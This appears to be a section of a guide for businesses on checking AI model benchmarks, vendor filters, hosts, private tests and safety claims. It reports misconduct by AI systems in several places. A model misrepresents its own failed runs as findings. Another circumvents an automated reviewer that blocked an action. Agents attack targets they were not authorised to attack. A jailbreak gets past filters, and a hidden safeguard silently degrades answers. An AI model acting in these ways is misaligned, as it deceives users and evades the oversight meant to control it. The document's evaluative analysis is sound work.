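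| The firm has vetted access to Mythos | The Mythos score, if its access lifts the relevant filters |
| The firm is deciding whether Fable is worth its higher price over Opus | Both models' scores on the tasks that Fable handles alone |

The comparison in the last row comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks. That seven-point advantage applies only to tasks the filters don't affect. On the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6%.

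The average fallback rate is a poor guide for any one customer. An accountancy firm might never see a fallback, but a virology laboratory would have seen one on almost every request. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be right because they cover different mixtures of work.

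The model can change partway through a conversation. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", in which one flagged message can send later messages in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Refusals can also come partway through a task, and a firm that tests only the opening request will miss these. The biology software company LatchBio found that, on most of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The typical refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands, often once the model had opened a biological data file.

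Safety scores need the same check as ability scores. In one of Anthropic's simulated attacks on Fable 5.1, paddo reports, the filters sent 64% of requests to an older fallback model, and every successful attempt involved an answer from that model. None succeeded on the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. A customer who buys Fable for its resistance to attack is therefore also relying on the fallback model's resistance.

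### Why Anthropic uses filters, and how they changed

Anthropic justifies the filters by saying that the model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that harmless and harmful requests often look alike. Vaccine researchers, for instance, may need to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic set the filters broadly enough to catch many harmless requests because it wanted to release the model sooner. It later wrote that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It also considered an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for the user than a refusal. This is a reasonable trade for most customers, and Anthropic disclosed it on launch day, but it heavily burdens a few professions.

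Three days after launch, Anthropic withdrew both models. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to bar foreign nationals, and because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

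The model returned under the same name but with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. According to paddo, an outside tester re-ran its benchmark and found the same model, with a filter sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Some users had thought the model itself had got worse. A coding score from early June may therefore overstate the coding performance a customer got in July.

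Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that an update then cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5. The 55.56% figure on GPQA Diamond is therefore an outdated guide to the current product. In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms from its cybersecurity filters with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output in its index.

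Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and kept the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations with a legitimate need in either field can apply for Mythos. Because Anthropic has adjusted the filters so often, buyers should measure the fallback rate of Fable 5.2 on their own requests rather than rely on a figure from an earlier version.

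### The app and the developer interface

Filters are only one difference between a vendor's app and its developer interface. An app also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. In pre-launch tests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded less well than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site. A company that builds a wellbeing app on the developer interface doesn't get those instructions automatically, so it would have to write and test its own. The same applies to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic says the system prompt improved that model's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai.

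Effort settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Fable 5.1 scores 58 on Artificial Analysis's index at low effort and 66 at max, where it uses 11 times as many output tokens. The second-highest setting scores 65 and costs $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at max. Opus 5, an older model, scores 63 at max, which is higher than Fable 5.1 scores at low effort. Vals AI ran both Fable models at max.

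A firm's own instructions can cause refusals too. Many developers ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes in a separate field. On current Claude models with safety filters, this can trigger a filter against extracting the model's private reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt. Anthropic also charges for them.

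### The same weights on different hosts

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Dozens of companies may sell access to the same model under the same name at different prices. Some save money by storing each weight in fewer bits, which engineers call quantization. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 at four, so the smaller copy needs far fewer chips. Careful quantization often does little harm, and some developers release quantized weights themselves. A company hosting the model can also shorten the context window, cap the length of answers or misread the format of the model's tool calls. Many of these faults are accidental, and the company may not know about them.

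Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, publishes the Kimi vendor verifier, a tool for finding such faults. It sends the same requests to a host and to Moonshot's own service. Each request gives the model some tools, such as a search function, and the verifier records whether the model calls one and whether the call is in the right format. Tool calls are worth testing because software can check them automatically and a single misplaced bracket can stop an agent mid-job.

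The verifier measures agreement with an F1 score, which combines two rates. Suppose that out of 2,000 requests, Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,000 and the host on 900, and that 810 of these are the same requests. The host's calls match Moonshot's 90% of the time (810/900), and they cover 81% of Moonshot's calls (810/1,000). The F1 score is

2 × 0.90 × 0.81 / (0.90 + 0.81) = 85%

That figure means little without a baseline. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two runs on Moonshot's own service would not match perfectly. If those runs match 86% of the time, the host is fine, but if they match 97% of the time, the host has a problem. Badly formatted calls are easier to interpret, since a working host should produce almost none. Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits when they look bad, but a buyer can run the verifier instead of relying on Moonshot's published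 results.

Academic auditors have developed more general tests. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested statistically whether answers from commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models could have come from the same source as answers from the original weights. Of 31 services, 11 gave detectably different answers. Those answers were not necessarily worse, but a buyer who chose a Llama model for its published scores could not assume that those 11 services would achieve those scores.

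A host could probably hide a substitution if it wanted to. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several detection methods against hosts that compressed the model or replaced it for only some requests. Tests that use only the text of the answers did poorly on such subtle changes. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each token worked better, but many hosts don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that could certify which model is running, but the host would have to cooperate. For now, a contract that names the exact weights and the number of bits can usefully supplement testing.

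The same proprietary model can also behave differently on different hosts. Anthropic's automatic fallback is in beta on its own developer interface and on one of the two versions of Claude sold through Google Cloud. Customers elsewhere have to build the retry into their own software. A firm that moves from one cloud company to another could therefore get refusals where it used to get answers.

### When answers get worse after launch

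Users often suspect that a vendor has quietly weakened a model to save money. The best-documented case had a different cause. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in its own systems:

- From 5 August 2025, its routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. A change in how it balanced traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
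- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In the same period, a change to the way the software picks each token exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes made it drop the most probable one.

The faults overlapped and affected different users, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some people got bad answers repeatedly while their colleagues noticed nothing. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that statement, but the three faults explain the kinds of errors that users reported.

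*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes two incidents in 2026 that involved deliberate changes. In the first, Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, and a wave of complaints followed from developers who said that it performed worse. The second, later in the year, involved a safeguard in the first version of Fable 5. When a user asked for help with building advanced AI models, Fable 5 still answered, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

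AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The episode matters to buyers in every field because only a test of the answers could have revealed the change. The customer's logs would have correctly named Fable 5 as the model that produced each weakened answer.

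### A routine for checking what you are served

1. Fix the version. Use a dated model name where the vendor offers one, because a general name may move to a newer model without warning. Write down the host, the effort setting, the output limit and the system prompt, and for an open-weight model the number of bits per weight.
2. Decide what should happen to a refused request. Anthropic's default setting picks the fallback model for you, and Anthropic can change that choice. You can instead name up to three models yourself. Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a matching option for test runs.
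3. Log which model answered. In Anthropic's interface, the `model` field names the model that produced the answer, `stop_details` gives the category of a refusal, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. If answers arrive word by word, check that list at the end, because the opening message still names the original model when a switch happens partway through.
4. Collect 100 prompts whose answers a program can check. Most should resemble everyday work. Include some tool calls, a few long inputs and some harmless requests close to the filters' subjects.
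5. Run each prompt four times on the vendor's own service and save the results as a baseline.
6. Repeat the run on each host before signing a contract, after every announced change, and once a week.
7. Investigate if the pass rate falls by more than five points, or if a prompt that never fell back before does so in two of its four runs.

The five-point threshold is two standard errors of the difference between two runs. If the baseline is 85%, each run of 400 answers has a standard error of at most 1.8 points, and the difference between two runs has one of at most 2.5. Chance will produce a fall of five points about 2% of the time, or roughly once a year with weekly runs, so it makes sense to repeat the run before complaining to anyone. This routine will detect a true fall of ten points nearly every time and a true fall of five points about half the time. With 2,000 input tokens and 1,000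 output tokens per prompt, a run costs about $22 at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40 per million.

The weekly run will still miss small or intermittent faults. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests, only about three of these 400 answers would have been affected. Even at the 16% peak, a drop in the pass rate on misrouted requests from 85% to 60% would have lowered the overall pass rate by only four points. Staff should have an easy way to report a bad answer with the log entry attached, since a cluster of reports may reveal a fault sooner than the weekly run.

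If the pass rate falls, the developer can check the log first. A rise in fallbacks or refusals points to the filters, and the developer can often fix it by rewording a prompt or applying for vetted access. If the log looks normal, the developer can run the same prompts on the vendor's own service that day. If only the host's score has fallen, the problem is with the host. If both scores have fallen, the vendor has probably changed something, and the developer can send the saved answers as evidence with a complaint.

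## Testing a model on your own work

A firm may still not know how much of a model's work its staff would accept after it has confirmed the vendor's score, found the benchmark sound and checked that it is getting the right model. Software grades most benchmarks, and it checks only what it was programmed to check. Colleagues also want code they can maintain, and clients want a report they can use without rewriting.

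### When people review code that passed the tests

METR, a research nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, measured this gap in a study published in March 2026. Four software maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed AI-written fixes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The other two maintain Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool.

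The maintainers reviewed 296 AI fixes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The fixes came from four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests reject good work. The tests did so on one of 27 tasks, a far lower rate than OpenAI's auditors found among the tasks that its model kept failing.

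METR also mixed in 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which fixes were human, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Most of the rejections were close calls, since on average the maintainers judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to acceptable.

METR used this 68% as its baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages for the five models:

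| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Fixes that pass the automated tests | about 58% |
| Fixes the maintainers accept, adjusted for the human baseline | about 33% |
| Fixes the maintainers accept, unadjusted | about 23% |

The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI code with human code, because it accounts for how strict the reviewers are. The unadjusted figure is better for planning, because every rejected fix takes up someone's time, whoever wrote it.

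The baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, so it has a standard error of nearly seven points, which METR left out of its calculation. Including this error raises the standard error of the 24-point gap to about four points, so the gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest fixes, so it is unclear whether the larger gap reflects a stricter project or a stricter reviewer. The gap a firm finds with its own reviewers could easily fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

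The maintainers rejected fixes that had passed the tests mainly because they didn't solve the reported problem, broke other code, or were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from code that failed the tests to code that was only badly written. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Even when METR counted any fix that was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the scores were still roughly half the automated ones.

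METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally revises. It thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well over a year old. Some conditions helped the models, though, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

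Feedback doesn't always make a model's work usable. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from supplied data. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new errors, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. This is one person's experience with an older model, but a firm running its own test should also count the time spent writing feedback.

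### Newer models and other kinds of work

Models have improved quickly since METR's study. The Remote Labor Index, which CAIS developed with Scale AI, measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the agent succeeds if its version is at least as good.

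When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about double the score of Claude Opus 4.8. In its November 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

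Some of this improvement comes from the harness, because CAIS tested the mid-2026 models with better supporting software than the first agents had. Even so, a rise from six projects to 99 in about a year means any private test goes out of date fast. A firm that tried AI for this kind of work in 2025 and gave up should try again, but expect to reject more than half of what it gets.

The types of failure also matter for planning, because they affect who can check the work. Scale AI sorted the failed submissions from the first round and found that 45.6% were below professional standard, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as a truncated video or an empty folder. It takes an architect to recognize a poor floor plan, though a clerk can spot an empty folder in seconds.

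Epoch AI has tested models on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff.

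*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% isn't the share of tasks completed. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a manager who read only the conclusion would have believed it.

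Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the same test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November Epoch repeated the test with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie at the top of its general capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch's own work and Astra scored 65%. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task. The size of the 17-point gap is uncertain because the test had only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A buyer can conclude little more than that Fable 5.2 is probably better at Epoch's kind of work.

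Models rank in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poorly at software engineering. GPT-6 Astra, from the previous generation, had a similar split. It led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). An overall index averages across kinds of work, so it hides the differences that matter most to a buyer with only one kind.

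### Can a buyer just halve the benchmark score?

According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests, so a buyer might consider halving every published score instead of running a private test. The table compares this rule with cases in which the same model took an easier or public test and then a stricter or private one. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from Deng and colleagues. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, and its figures in the table come from Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers and wrote new, unpublished tasks to extend GDPval.

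| Model and comparison | First score | Second score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, automated tests to maintainers (adjusted) | 58% | 33% | 58% |
| Five models, automated tests to maintainers (unadjusted) | 58% | 23% | 39% |
| GPT-5, SWE-Bench Pro, public to private code | 41.8% | 15.7% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Bench Pro, public to private code | 42.7% | 9.1% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5, GDPval, public to unpublished tasks | 78.6% | 65.3% | 83% |
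| Claude Opus 5, GDPval, public to unpublished tasks | 85.6% | 62.9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, GDPval, public to unpublished tasks | 85.2% | 57.8% | 68% |

The share kept runs from 21% to 83%. Half is a fair middle guess, but a buyer who relied on it would have expected more than twice what Sonnet 4 delivered on private code, and far too little from Fable 5 on professional tasks. The second test may simply be harder than the first in some of these cases, but many buyers' own work is harder too.

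The rule is even less accurate when the type of work changes. In late 2025, the best models solved about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified. Halving that score would have predicted success on about 37% of Remote Labor Index tasks, but the best agent succeeded on 2.5%.

Halving also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help a buyer choose between models. Fable 5 has the lowest public GDPval score of the five models on Mercor's list but the highest score on the unpublished tasks. The rule is useful for a first budget, before anyone has run a test, but only if the work is much like the benchmark's.

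### Success that has to be repeated

If a job has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, and both assumptions can be wrong. An agent that corrects half its mistakes has an effective success rate of 97.5% per step, which gives 78% over ten steps. Mistakes also tend to cluster. If a model handles typed invoices perfectly and always fails on handwritten ones, it will process a long run of typed invoices without error, however low its average score.

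*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on easy questions. Google published the exam on 24 November. It has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

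The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a family only if the model answers consistently across repeated runs and all the variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, ahead of Google's own models.

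Suppose that to pass a family, a model must answer each of its four prompts correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass only 61% of families. The leading models did much better because their mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of question. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. This concentration helps a buyer, who can find the kinds of task a model often gets wrong and keep them for people.

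The exam probably overstates how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The scores are a better guide to the gap between being usually right and always right than to how often a chatbot will make simple mistakes in everyday use.

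Models do less well on business tasks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports that Fable 5 reliably solved 57.8% of the company's office-style tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has a reason to stress the remaining problems, but it also calls Fable 5 the most capable business agent it has measured.

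A firm can measure reliability cheaply by running 20 of its test tasks five times each. If the model succeeds every time on 12 tasks, sometimes on four and never on the other four, its average success rate might be about 70%. The firm can then look at what those 12 tasks have in common and automate that kind of work first.

### How to run a private test

1. Draw the tasks at random from recent records, such as last quarter's support tickets or contract reviews. Staff who pick from memory tend to choose interesting cases and forget the dull ones that fill most of the week.

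The choice of tasks also limits what the result means. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by the freelance marketplace Upwork that used 322 completed client jobs but left out open-ended and complex work. A good score on that test would be weak evidence that a model could handle a job with a vague brief.

2. Write down the standard before anyone sees an output. In Upwork's test, expert freelancers gave each job between 5 and 20 criteria and marked some as critical or important. A job passed only if it met all of those.

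Small changes in the standard for success can change the score a lot. According to Fortune (2026), a study at MIT rated AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits and 9 meant superior. Models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks in late 2025, but their success rate at 9 never exceeded 50%.

3. Give the model what a new employee would get, including templates, house rules and past examples. Fix the model version, effort setting and number of feedback rounds, and apply the same limits to every model in the test.

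4. Include a cheaper model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5.

5. Mix in human work on similar tasks, in the same format. Without METR's 47 human fixes, its readers would have blamed the models for rejections that human code would also have received.

6. Have someone who didn't run the models do the grading, with the names removed. A second person should grade about a fifth of the work independently, to show how far the result depends on the grader.

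7. Time the work with a clock. Record how long people spend writing instructions, reviewing, giving feedback and making repairs.

The last step matters because people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as METR's earlier research shows. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did tasks that METR had randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now out of date. METR reported in February 2026 that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, although the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

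### From an acceptance rate to a cost

The insurer in the first section tried a model on 50 jobs from its backlog, and its engineers accepted 24 of the results, or 48%. Suppose the insurer also slips in 25 past changes by its own staff, and the engineers accept 20 of them, or 80%. The model's adjusted score is then 48/80 = 60%. The standard error is large, about 11 points, because both samples are small.

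To find out whether the model saves money, the insurer needs the unadjusted 48% and the time its engineers spent. Suppose an engineer costs $90 an hour and takes two hours to do a job alone, which comes to $180. An attempt by Fable 5.2 that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $6. Reviewing it takes 20 minutes, or $30. If the engineers reject the attempt, one of them does the job from scratch. For simplicity, suppose that nobody reviews the engineers' own work. The average cost per job is

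$6 + $30 + 0.52 × $180 = $130

That is 28% less than doing everything by hand. If reviewing takes an hour instead, the average cost rises to $190 and the insurer loses money, even with the same model and acceptance rate.

The break-even acceptance rate is the cost of an attempt and its review divided by the cost of doing the job by hand. That is 20% ($36/$180) with a 20-minute review and 53% ($96/$180) with an hour's review. The $6 for the model hardly matters in either case, so the insurer would gain more from making outputs quicker to check than from negotiating a lower price per token. Asking the model for a short list of what it changed and how it tested each change may help more than switching models.

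These sums leave out the cost of accepting bad work by mistake. A missed error in a marketing draft may cost nothing, while one in a claims calculation could cost more than the whole project saves. The insurer should therefore recheck a sample of accepted jobs a month later.

### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks needed depends on the decision. Fifty are plenty to tell whether the insurer's 48% is above its 20% break-even point, since the standard error is seven percentage points. Choosing between two similar models takes many more.

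Suppose one model's true acceptance rate is 70% and another's is 80%, and the firm gives each model a separate random sample of tasks. The number of tasks per model is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) ] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here the answer is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 tasks per model. Telling 50% from 80% takes only about 36.

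The firm can save a lot of grading by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. The number then depends on how often exactly one of the models succeeds:

*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *s* is the share of tasks on which only one model succeeds and *d* is the gap between their rates. If the models split on 20% of tasks, telling 70% from 80% takes about 150 tasks. If they split on 14%, it takes about 100. If their successes are unrelated, they split on 38%, and the answer is 290 again.

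Running the same few tasks many times is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a useful test on private company code, in which eight combinations of model and harness each ran ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). If all 80 runs were independent, the standard error would be about five points. If the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, the effective sample is ten tasks, and the standard error is about 15 points.

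The firm should choose the number of tasks in advance. If it keeps adding tasks until one model looks better, chance alone will produce a winner more often than the 5% in the formula. A sensible plan is to run 50 tasks to decide whether any model is worth using, then 100 more on the best two if their prices differ enough to justify the grading. If the results still don't show which is better, the firm can buy the one with the lower cost per accepted job.

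## Judging claims about safety and accuracy

Fifty jobs are enough to estimate how much of a model's work a firm will accept, but they reveal very little about rare failures. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier once in 1,000 jobs, a test of 50 jobs will miss the problem 95% of the time. Vendors can run bigger tests, but outsiders usually can't repeat them because the tasks are internal. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

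OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra makes two claims about safety and accuracy. In a hacking test, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of runs, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an internal test of hallucinations (false or invented statements), Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%.

### How OpenAI got the 0%

The hacking test followed a real attack. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the hacking benchmark ExploitGym was central to a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. For the test, OpenAI then took some of ExploitGym's hardest problems, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It planted another copy of the text on a honeypot, a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. A run failed if the model attacked the honeypot.

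Astra never cheated on this test, and it solved 1.3% of the problems. OpenAI reports in the system card that it built no training exercises to match the test, although its training penalises cheating in general. If that is true, the result is good evidence that Astra learned something broader than how to pass this test.

OpenAI has published three figures for Sol on this test: 48.2% in the launch table, 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% in a later appendix. The last figure comes from a slightly updated version of the test, and different effort settings may explain the gap between the first two. All three are so far above zero that Astra's advantage can't be luck.

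It is harder to say how close to zero Astra's true rate is, because the system card's description of the test gives percentages without the number of runs. According to the appendix, Sol legitimately solved 0.3% of the problems at maximum effort. With fewer than 286 runs, even one success would round to more than 0.3%, so Sol had at least that many. Astra probably had a similar number.

### What a clean record proves

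Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

upper bound = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
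|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If Astra had about 300 runs, its 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

Firms can use the same table to plan their own tests. The insurer's attempts in the previous section cost $6 each. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost $18,000, and even if every run were correct, the model could still make one wrong payment in 1,000. A firm that can't accept that risk would do better to have a person approve each payment.

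The rule also assumes independent trials, and safety tests often repeat one situation many times. OpenAI tested "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra, against malicious emails. None of 2,638 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.11% if the attempts are independent. But the attempts came in 100 chains, and in each chain an automated attacker kept revising one email. If the attempts in a chain tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%. The honeypot test has a similar weakness, because OpenAI planted only two services for all the runs.

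The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a different simulated hacking exercise, in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

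A buyer who read only the launch page might have expected a rate near zero in both versions. OpenAI published the institute's results in its own system card and warns that the honeypot result is limited evidence about other tasks. The practical lesson for customers is to write down what an agent must not do, since one clearer instruction cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%.

### What counts as a failure

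A vendor can make a failure rate much higher or lower by choosing which event to count. Another of OpenAI's tests measures what a model does after an automated reviewer blocks an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying something similar. In 0.3% of runs, it went further and exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up. The launch table lists Sol at 0.29% on an "internal circumvention benchmark", which appears to be the narrower count. Astra scored zero on both.

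A related test covers warnings from the work environment itself, such as a message denying access to a file. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI says most of these situations were low-stakes. Astra's result is a large improvement, but the launch table leaves it out while including the tests with 0% results.

The hallucination figure has a bigger problem, because OpenAI doesn't define it. The row probably measures how often a model misstates its own capabilities, for example by saying it has checked a website when it has no web access. The text of OpenAI's launch page describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make such misstatements. That matches the row, where 12.2% is about three times 4.2%. Most readers would instead assume that 4.2% is how often Astra gets a fact wrong. The figure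 is useful to someone who delegates work to an agent, but it reveals little about whether Astra will invent a court case.

No one can work out the margin of error either, because the Stanford researchers who looked for the number of test items didn't find it. Forlini reports that Astra's figure briefly fell to 2% on launch day, while Sol's fell to 9.4%. For a few hours, Astra looked almost five times better than Sol instead of three times.

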